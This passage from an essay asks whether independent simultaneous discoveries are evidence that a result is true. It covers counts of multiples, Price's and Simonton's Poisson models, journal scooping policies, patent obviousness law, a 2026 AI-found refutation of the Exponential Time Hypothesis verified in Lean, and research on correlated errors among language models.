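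This count is especially useful for testing whether agreement is a sign of truth, because a project enters the data before editors or readers have judged it and stays there even if nobody publishes it. In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University deposited structures of the same complex one week apart in 2013. The complex consists of an enzyme called P450cam and the protein that supplies it with electrons. The Irvine team had chemically linked the two proteins to hold them together, while the Leiden team had combined crystallography with magnetic measurements. The Leiden team learned of the other structure while their paper was under review, and wrote that the position and orientation it gave were "essentially identical with ours". Since the methods differed, a flaw in one would probably not have produced the same arrangement in the other.

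Hill and Stein studied credit and did not set out to count how often rival structures agreed. The structures are now public, so someone could do this, and it would be a much fairer test of the collective-confirmation argument than any list of famous cases. But in companion work, Hill and Stein found that competition makes structural biologists rush and lowers the quality of their work. The structures of proteins with the most co-discoverers may therefore also have the most errors, though hurried researchers won't necessarily make the same ones.

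Deryc Painter and colleagues looked for multiples in the vocabulary of evolutionary medicine, a field that applies ideas about evolution to disease. They found 3,488 technical words that had not appeared in the field's papers between 1991 and 2006, entered between 2007 and 2011, and were used again in a later year. In 197 cases (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the same word in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate is more like 2% to 3%, because some of these pairs came from one author. Two authors who import the same word may also use it differently, and the count excludes words that nobody used again.

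Michaël Bikard looked for simultaneous discoveries by examining how scientists share credit. He searched the biomedical literature for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite side by side, and found 10,927, as he explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. He then measured how similar the papers in each pair were, using their wording, the number of months between them, how often authors cite them together, and whether a journal printed them back to back.

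That is about one pair for every 2,700 papers in PubMed, the database he searched. But Bikard could detect a pair only if both papers had at least five citations and he could read the full text of at least three papers citing both. If one paper in twenty met these conditions, about 1.5% of the eligible papers would belong to a pair. The method suits his study of why one version of an idea succeeds and another does not. It is a poor way to find shared errors, because scientists seldom keep crediting both papers for a result once it is found to be wrong.

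The lowest figure comes from American patents. Until 2013, the law favoured the first person to invent something over the first to apply, so when two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an *interference*. Ina Ganguli and colleagues collected 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from the matching years.

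| Population | What counts as a multiple | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Academic scientists, 1966 | Somebody has already anticipated the current project | 1.2%, or about 2.5% over a whole project |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams finish before either can see the other's work | Just under 5% of projects; 2.9% chance of losing |
| New words in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two papers introduce a word in the same year | 5.6% at most |
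| Biomedical papers | Later authors keep citing two papers together | One pair per 2,700 papers, probably far too low |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office decides an interference | 0.02% |

The two lowest rates depend on somebody noticing the overlap and treating it as one discovery. The other rates imply a chance of a few in a hundred that another team is about to publish the same thing, which is the most reasonable estimate for an ordinary project. Scientists expect a much higher risk. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to be scooped between finishing a very promising project and publishing it. The average answer was 27%, but the figure was 8% in the most comparable group of real projects. The biologists may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap, or they may simply remember the times it happened.

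Merton's view that singletons are the exception is hard to reconcile with these rates if he meant that most discoveries are in fact made more than once. If he meant only that most discoveries are potential multiples, no count could refute him, and Whitty quotes Merton himself calling the view an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis".

### Would somebody else have made the discovery?

A low rate of simultaneous discovery does not by itself mean that a discovery would have been lost without its discoverer, because somebody else might have made it later. Clancy estimates the chance by supposing that a project takes a year and carries a 2% to 3% risk that somebody else will publish the same thing first. If the original scientist drops the idea and the risk stays the same, the chance that nobody publishes it in the next twenty years is

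0.98²⁰ = 67%, or 0.97²⁰ = 54%.

If the project takes two years instead, the same risk is spread over twice the time, so the chance that nobody will have found the result after twenty years rises to between 74% and 82%.

Patent records suggest a similar picture over a longer period. In a large sample of American patents, examiners cited about 14% within ten years as a reason to reject a later application. Many of those later applicants only had to narrow their claims, so Clancy estimates that at most 8% of the inventions were reinvented within the decade, and does not place much weight on the figure. Some of the later applicants had probably copied, while other people who could have reinvented a device found the patent first and never tried.

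Some ideas attract more scientists than others, but the calculation treats them all as equally attractive. In the protein data, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers from races averaged 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. Hagstrom found that frequently cited scientists were more likely to have been beaten to a result by a rival. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it stays undiscovered for twenty years falls to 12% (0.9²⁰).

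An average can hide this difference. If nine ideas in ten have a 1% yearly chance of rediscovery and the tenth, more attractive idea has a 21% chance, the average is 3%, as before. After twenty years, 82% of the ordinary ideas are still undiscovered but only 1% of the attractive ones are, so "most discoveries would have been lost" and "the big ones were coming anyway" can both be true. Clancy thinks the discoveries at risk of being lost are those whose importance nobody could see in advance, because few people were looking for them.

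A subject that several fields need can be rediscovered many times over decades. *Branching processes* model lines of descent in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring and the line may die out. *Re-inventing Willis* lists Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine-Augustin Cournot as discovering them in the 1840s. Francis Galton and Henry Watson found them again in the 1870s, and at least five other individuals or groups did so between 1922 and 1947, including the statistician Ronald Fisher and the physicist William Shockley. A count that requires two papers in the same year would miss these rediscoveries.

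### Apples picked at random

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, took up the apples again in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of the thousand apples on a tree. On average there is one man to each apple, but they do not spread themselves out evenly. The chance that exactly *k* men reach for a given apple follows the *Poisson distribution*,

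P(k) = e^(−m) × mᵏ ÷ k!

where *m* is the average, here 1, and k! is the product of the whole numbers up to k. About 37% of the apples stay on the tree, 37% go to one man, and 26% have two or more hands on them.

Merton sorted his 264 multiples by the number of people who made each discovery. Price's model, in which a thousand people each reach at random for one of a thousand apples that stand for discoveries, also gives 264 multiples, so the two sets of figures can be compared directly.

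| Number of discoverers | Merton's multiples | Price's apples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 368 |
| One | Unknown | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five | 6 | 3 |
| Six or more | 11 | 0.6 |

Price's model matches Merton's list closely up to four discoverers but fails badly after that. A worse problem is that 264 of the 632 apples picked in Price's orchard, or 42%, are multiples, which is about ten times the rate in the protein data. An average of about 0.06 men per apple would bring the share down to 3%, but 94% of the apples would then stay on the tree, and only about five of 264 multiples would have three discoverers, whereas Merton had 51. No single average fits both Merton's list and the modern counts. His sources probably favoured discoveries with many claimants, and some discoveries must be far more likely than others to have several.

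The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who spent a decade collecting 1,434 multiples, used the Poisson model to argue against the idea that discoveries are inevitable. If ten people each have a 10% chance of making a discovery, there is a 26% chance that at least two will make it and a 35% chance that nobody will. Multiples can therefore be frequent even when each discovery could easily have been missed.

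In 1983, Richard Wanner and Brannigan, who had argued that discovery is a status other people grant, objected to the assumption that the chance of a discovery stays constant. News of a success stops other people from trying, so they preferred a model in which one discovery changes the odds of the next. Simonton later simulated six versions of the process, adding news of successes and failures and differences in the chance of success. All six gave the same distribution for the number of co-discoverers, but different numbers of discoveries that nobody makes. A good fit to the known multiples therefore cannot settle whether discoveries are inevitable, since that depends on the discoveries nobody made.

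None of these models includes false results. A model of how strongly agreement supports a result's truth would also need to include errors and the number of people who make each one.

### Finding multiples through citations

Li and colleagues also tested the Poisson model in their search for multiples among 40 million articles. They scored papers on a *disruption index*. To calculate it, they took the number of later papers that cite a paper but not its references, subtracted the number that cite both, and divided the result by the number that cite the paper, its references or both. A score near 1 means that later authors cite the paper in place of the older work it built on.

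They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had scores above 0.2 and at least 100 citations, and treated those that shared the same most-cited reference as a set of multiples. The distribution of set sizes had a long tail, with many more large sets than a Poisson distribution predicts. They found the same shape in Merton's list, in Simonton's and in 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank.

The long tail is believable because it appears in four different collections and is visible in Merton's figures above. We would expect it if some questions attract dozens of teams and most attract one. It does not show that discoveries are inevitable, which is what Li and colleagues conclude from it, because a few crowded questions are weak evidence about the many questions with one successful team or none.

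It is also doubtful whether their groups are multiples. In their DNA example, James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper displaced an incorrect triple-helix model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, and Li and colleagues count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's paper of the same year as an independent proposal of the double helix. But Watson had seen one of the X-ray photographs from Franklin's work before he and Crick built their model. In another example, Turing's paper displaces Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness, although Turing answered a different question, Hilbert's decision problem. Papers can displace the same reference without having the same result. The requirement of 100 citations also removes most errors before the counting starts.

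Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found a more specific fault in the index. On 11 November 1974 two teams, led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting, announced the same new particle, now called the J/ψ meson. They published in the same issue of a journal and cited each other. Anyone who later cited both papers was therefore citing each one together with one of its references, which lowers a paper's score. Both papers ended up in the bottom 1% on the disruption index, but would have been in the top 4% without the mutual citations. A search that relies on the index may therefore miss co-discoverers who cite each other.

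Kim and colleagues offered another method, which represents each paper by two lists of numbers, or *vectors*. A program follows random chains of citations and adjusts the vectors until they predict which papers appear near one another in the chains. One vector describes the work a paper drew on, and the other describes the work that drew on it. If later scientists use two papers for the same purposes, the papers' second vectors should be nearly the same.

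They applied this to 332,518 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society and found 18,417 pairs from the same year whose second vectors were each other's closest match. They then read the 80 papers in these pairs that had more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 were independent co-discoveries whose authors acknowledged this in the text, for instance by mentioning that they had recently heard of similar work elsewhere. Another 30 were by authors who had spread one finding over several papers. The remaining 16 were neither.

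So fewer than half of the best candidates were multiples in Merton's sense. If that proportion held for all the candidates, about 5% of the physics papers would belong to a multiple, close to the rate for proteins. But nobody has checked the less-cited papers, where the proportion is probably lower. The method has the same weakness as Bikard's for judging whether results are correct, because it finds papers that later scientists built on.

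### Theories that only one person reached

In *Convergence, Truth, and History*, the philosopher Colin McGinn accepts the collective-confirmation argument that independent people who reach the same view are probably right. He adds that a theory only one person reached is probably wrong, however many followers it has. His three examples of such solitary thinkers are Sigmund Freud, Albert Einstein and Ludwig Wittgenstein. He argues that if they had been right, somebody else would have reached the same ideas. He proposes as a law of discovery that "All true ideas are independently discoverable".

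The law may well be right, but it is about what people could discover, while his argument depends on how often they actually do. Suppose a theory has an even chance of being true, a true theory has a 3% chance of having a co-discoverer, and a false one has a 0.3% chance. Finding a co-discoverer raises the probability that the theory is true to 91% (0.03 ÷ 0.033), but finding none lowers it only to 49.3% (0.97 ÷ 1.967), because most true theories do not have one either.

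McGinn could answer that great theories are not ordinary results. But even if a true theory had a 10% chance of a co-discoverer and a false one had none, finding no co-discoverer would lower a theory's chance of being true only from 50% to 47%. To lower it to 20%, a true theory would need a 75% chance of a co-discoverer. That chance might build up over decades of separate work, at the rate Clancy suggests for important ideas, but separate work on a famous theory ends when the news of it spreads. Once Freud had published, anybody who might have had the same idea could read it in his books, so only the short period before then matters.

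Mendel is the rare case in which other people had time to find the same results, yet nobody else published them for 35 years. By McGinn's rule, a reader in 1895 should have suspected an error, even though Mendel's results were correct.

Einstein is a poor example for a different reason. In 1905, the year of Einstein's first paper on relativity, Henri Poincaré published the same equations for how measurements of length and time depend on motion, though he interpreted them differently. Physicists accept relativity because it has passed many tests, beginning with the motion of Mercury, and those tests would be good evidence even if nobody else had come close to discovering the theory. McGinn mentions that many people have been sceptical of relativity, but he does not discuss these tests.

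His argument about followers is stronger. People whom Freud persuaded add very little to the evidence, so their number is a bad reason to believe Freud, but it is not a reason to think him wrong. McGinn gives a better reason to think Freud wrong in his reply to a reader who defends him. He says that hardly any reputable child psychologists accept Freud's theories of childhood sexuality, because there is no evidence for them. If he is right, people who knew the theory well and had every chance to confirm it did not, which is much stronger evidence against it than the fact that nobody else arrived at it independently.

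## What journals, patent law and proof checkers make of a second discovery

Historians usually judge a simultaneous discovery long after the result has been shown to be right or wrong, but editors and judges have to do so much sooner. A journal editor may accept a second discovery as evidence that the first was correct, while a patent court may take it as evidence that the first was too obvious to patent. Mathematicians have less need of a second discovery as evidence, because they can check the proof.

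### Papers that come second

Scientists say they have been *scooped* when a rival publishes the same result first. Many journals reject the second paper because its result is no longer new. In January 2018 the staff editors of PLOS Biology announced a different policy in *The importance of being second*. They would consider papers that confirm or extend a recently published study, as they had already been doing case by case. Their reason, which was close to Merton's claim about truth, was that two groups who identify the same phenomenon independently and in parallel "increase the confidence in the results of the work".

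Researchers had six months to submit the second paper after the first appeared in a journal or as a preprint, a version posted online before peer review. The editors could make exceptions for papers submitted later.

Kim and Corn (2018), *Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped*, is an account of one of the first cases under the policy, written by the scientist who was scooped and the rival who published first. Jacob Corn's laboratory in Berkeley had found that some of the guide RNAs that steer the gene-editing enzyme Cas9 to its target can set off an immune response in cells. On 21 February 2018, with the paper written, Corn asked PLOS Biology whether it was interested. Two days later he learned that Jin-Soo Kim's laboratory in South Korea had just published the same core conclusion. Corn assumed that his paper would go unpublished, but the editor told him about the new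 policy. He submitted the paper on 26 February, and the journal accepted it.

PLOS extended the policy to all its journals in 2020, according to its *making strides in research reporting* (2021). A blog post about the extension, also called *The importance of being second*, described the editors' experience with scooped papers as exemplary but did not give the number received or accepted.

The present rules keep the six-month limit. PLOS Biology's *Journal Information* adds that the second paper must be at least as rigorous as the first, and that the journal will not consider preliminary studies submitted as placeholders. PLOS's general rules, in *Complementary Research*, require authors to cite and discuss the rival paper, and editors and reviewers ignore it when they judge how new the work is. PLOS Biology's *What We Publish* makes an exception for Discovery Reports, short papers on early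 findings, which lose this protection if another paper has already explained a mechanism that the report has not.

The journal eLife had a similar policy earlier. Eve Marder, then its deputy editor, wrote in *Scientific Publishing* (2017) that two papers reporting the same important finding at nearly the same time make each other more credible. eLife did not penalise a paper because a similar one had appeared a few weeks or months before, though its editors could still reject work that repeated a decades-old finding.

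Marder also encouraged laboratories to submit their papers together instead of racing. This removes the pressure to skip controls, which matters because Hill and Stein found that competition lowers the quality of protein structures. But if two laboratories compare results before either has finished, the second is less likely to report a different answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the result is correct.

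eLife has since gone further. According to eLife's *Editorial Process*, it reviews only preprints, and publishes every paper it reviews instead of accepting or rejecting it afterwards. Reviewers can therefore no longer sink a paper for coming second, although editors still choose which preprints to send out for review.

### Accidental and planned replication

PLOS Biology's editors argued that a scooped study is "even better" evidence than a deliberate replication done afterwards. Corn's study shows why they might think so. His laboratory chose its methods before anyone had announced the answer, so it could not have chosen them to match that answer. The two groups tested different cells and different guide RNAs, which made it less likely that an oddity of one experiment would turn up in the other. Corn added no experiments after reading Kim's paper because he wanted to keep the confirmation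 accidental.

The policy doesn't require that restraint. The editors even hoped that authors would use the six months to support their results more fully and perhaps extend those of the first paper. A group that does so is much like the physicists who searched their old data for the Θ⁺ after hearing where to look. Corn saw this danger and approved of the time limit because it favours studies that were nearly finished. A reader judging how much the second paper adds needs to know when its authors finished their analysis, which may be months before they submitted.

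An accidental replication is also cheap, because the second laboratory has already spent the money. Merton defended duplicated research against administrators who thought it wasteful, but much of its value is lost if nobody will publish the second study.

People can commit to publishing the outcome of a planned replication, whatever it is, and this advantage can outweigh all of the above. Suppose a new result has a 50% chance of being true, and a laboratory that tries to replicate it will succeed 80% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is not. A success raises the probability that the result is true to 89% (0.8 ÷ 0.9), and a failure lowers it to 18% (0.2 ÷ 1.1).

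If five other laboratories were already working on the question, and only those that find the result write it up, readers learn that at least one of them found it. That is almost certain if the result is true, but it also happens 41% of the time if the result is false (1 − 0.9⁵), so the probability rises only to 71%. The figures for protein structures suggest that few projects have so many rivals, but projects in a fashionable field such as gene editing may well.

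PLOS Biology's policy covers papers that "confirm or extend" earlier ones, but a laboratory that looked for an effect and saw nothing may not think it has a paper. For planned work, the journal addresses this by reviewing the design of a preregistered article before data collection and provisionally accepting the article before anyone knows the result. Researchers can't use this route for an accidental replication, because they don't know that they are replicating anything.

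The two kinds of study also test slightly different claims. A planned replication copies the original procedure, so a failure counts directly against the original finding. A scooped study usually uses different materials and methods, so a success supports a broader conclusion. If it fails, the original finding may be wrong, or the change of method may be responsible.

### Second inventors in court

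An invention cannot be patented in the United States if it would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Obviousness is hard to judge years later, because most inventions look simple once explained. Courts therefore also consider evidence of what happened at the time, called *secondary considerations*, such as whether the industry praised the invention.

Near-simultaneous invention is one of these considerations, and it usually helps the patent's challenger. If several people came up with the same device at about the same time, perhaps any competent engineer could have done so. According to the patent law blog Patently-O (2008), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, had discussed near-simultaneous invention much less often than the other considerations.

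The leading recent case is about a bundle breaker, a machine that separates stacked sheets of corrugated board. Geo. M. Martin Company sued a competitor, Alliance, for infringing its patent on a breaker. After the jury failed to agree on a verdict, the trial judge ruled that the invention had been obvious. Chief Judge Rader (2010), in *Geo. M. Martin Co. v. Alliance Machine Systems International LLC*, upheld that ruling for the Federal Circuit. The court, as quoted by the law firm Foley, called independent inventions made within a short time "persuasive evidence" that the machine needed only "ordinary mechanical or engineering skill". Finnegan's *Secondary Considerations Not Enough to Overcome Strong Evidence of Obviousness* (2010) reports the outcome as its title suggests, so the rival inventions were not the only reason Martin lost.

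In *Ecolochem* (2000), the Federal Circuit repeated an earlier statement that near-simultaneous invention by "equally talented inventors" working independently "may or may not be an indication of obviousness", depending on all the circumstances. The inventors' talent matters. Newton and Leibniz both developed the calculus, but that is no evidence that an ordinary mathematician of the 1670s could have done it.

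The number of people who tried also matters. If fifty teams attack a hard problem and each has a 2% chance of solving it within the year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A difficult invention that many people want may therefore have a second inventor. A court that hears only about the successes can't tell such an invention from an easy one that two people tried and both managed.

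The University of California's scientists had shown that the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 could cut DNA in a test tube, and the Broad Institute held patents on using it in plant and animal cells. The university argued that the step from test tube to cells must have been obvious, because several groups got it working in such cells within months of one another. The patent office's appeal board disagreed, reasoning that the rush showed how much people wanted to try the method in cells, but not that they had reason to expect success. The Federal Circuit upheld the board's decision in September 2018, as IPWatchdog's *Simultaneous Invention as Secondary Evidence of Obviousness* (2019) recounts.

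Timing also matters, for much the same reason as in journals. Foley quotes a later decision in which the court treated simultaneous invention as relevant only if it came within a short time of the original. Somebody who makes the same machine five years later can draw on five more years of other people's work, and may have seen the original.

A second discovery can be evidence both that a result is correct and that it was easy to find. Corn's finding could have been both. Courts also have little need for agreement as evidence that an invention works, since they can examine the machine.

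### Two refutations in October 2026

Computer scientists recently made a simultaneous discovery, but almost nobody relied on the agreement as evidence that the result was correct. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed number *c* greater than zero.

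On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis found by an AI model. OpenAI's came out first, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic's followed in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Both algorithms take 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps. The exponent shrinks as a fraction of *n* as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below *cn* for every constant *c* > 0.

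Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that both models found their algorithms on 16 October, ten days before either company published. So neither model could have taken the idea from the other company's paper. Two refutations in one day of a hypothesis that had stood for 27 years are strong evidence that the problem was ripe for solution. Both companies had models capable of such work and were giving them famous open problems.

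But language models learn mathematics from largely the same published literature, and the two models arrived at the same running time, so they may have taken similar approaches. If one approach contained a subtle mistake, the other could have contained it too.

No one can test the algorithms by running them either, so the refutation rests entirely on proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider worked out from OpenAI's paper that the version achieving the published bound still tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store even a tiny part of an input that large.

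Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Human experts check proofs less reliably. Harald Helfgott found a serious error in László Babai's famous algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure 14 months after Babai announced it, and Babai then repaired it. Lean would have rejected the faulty step immediately.

Lean cannot check whether the theorem in a file is the one people care about, so a file could contain a flawless proof about a badly defined problem. In this case the formal theorems differed from the printed ones. OpenAI's Lean theorem gives a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but one still fast enough to refute ETH. Both companies' Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers count them on a model of an ordinary computer. On 6 November Carlos Toledo, working with Anthropic's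 model Claude, reported machine-checked proofs that connect the two.

The last part is the wording of the theorem. Anthropic's models had compared its Lean proof with the printed one, and other instances of the same models had reviewed it. This is the weakest kind of agreement, because a copy of a model that misread the definition of ETH would probably make the same mistake. But the statement is short enough for a person to read. Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements, and Szeider examined OpenAI's and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the slower bound.

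Five days before the announcements, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he assumes a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise. On 28 October he wrote that he had not verified OpenAI's proof, but that it was now safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then he could point to the Lean proof, Anthropic's paper, and simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. He did not say which of these had persuaded him.

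O'Donnell and Kintali already knew the answer, so their papers are useful as checks rather than as independent discoveries. Someone who rewrites a proof in a simpler form has to understand why it works, and other people can then follow it. A month after the announcements, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simpler refutation. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are also studying OpenAI's proof.

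The hypothesis had itself gained support from a kind of agreement. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis, usually to show that some other problem is hard. Each paper correctly stated what would follow if the hypothesis were true, but the number of papers was never evidence that it was. Fortnow notes that those problems may still be hard, since a conclusion can be true even if the assumption behind it is false.

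### If nobody had checked

If Lean did not exist and two companies had simply announced that their models had refuted ETH, the strength of their agreement as evidence would have depended on how often different models make the same mistake. Researchers have measured this on tests with known answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several hundred models on two public leaderboards and a task that involved judging job applicants' CVs. On one of the leaderboards, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two of Meta's models matched on 97% of their shared errors, which is unsurprising because one was built on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, though neither company had announced any connection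 between them. Someone who consulted the second model after the first would have learned almost nothing new.

More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, which makes checking one leading model against another less useful. Better models may have stopped making careless mistakes, leaving the ones that the evidence or the question makes likely, as Knight and Leveson suggested about well-tested programs.

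Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time and their failures are independent. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right 79% of the time (0.36 ÷ 0.456), compared with 96% in the earlier case of ten equally likely errors. In practice, models also tend to fail on the same questions, which lowers the 79% further.

Agreement between models can still be informative. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gave 37 models a test of more than 12,000 questions, most with ten possible answers. On 160 questions, every model gave an answer marked wrong. If the models had been guessing among the nine wrong answers, about 23% of them would typically have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six others 36 did. The researchers went back to the questions and traced this kind of agreement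 to flaws in the test's answer key.

Agreement about ETH would have been weaker evidence than agreement on such a test. The hypothesis is either true or false, so any two models that wrongly announced a refutation would have given the same answer. A company whose model found nothing would also have had nothing to announce. If two solvers are each right 60% of the time, their agreement on a yes-or-no question raises the probability that their answer is correct only from 60% to 69%, even if their errors are independent.

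Checking a proof changes the probability that it is correct far more than a second discovery does. Suppose a check always passes a correct proof and passes a wrong one once in a thousand times. After a successful check, the probability is 99.933% with one announcement and 99.956% with two. The second announcement adds nine percentage points without the check and about two hundredths of a point with it.

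This also holds outside mathematics whenever somebody can check a result directly. Adams and Le Verrier's agreement was a good reason to search for Neptune, but once Galle had seen the planet, it hardly mattered how many people had predicted it. Biologists seldom have a check as decisive as Galle's observation or as easy to run as Lean. When Corn's laboratory found the same immune response as Kim's, its experiments were the best check on Kim's result available at the time.
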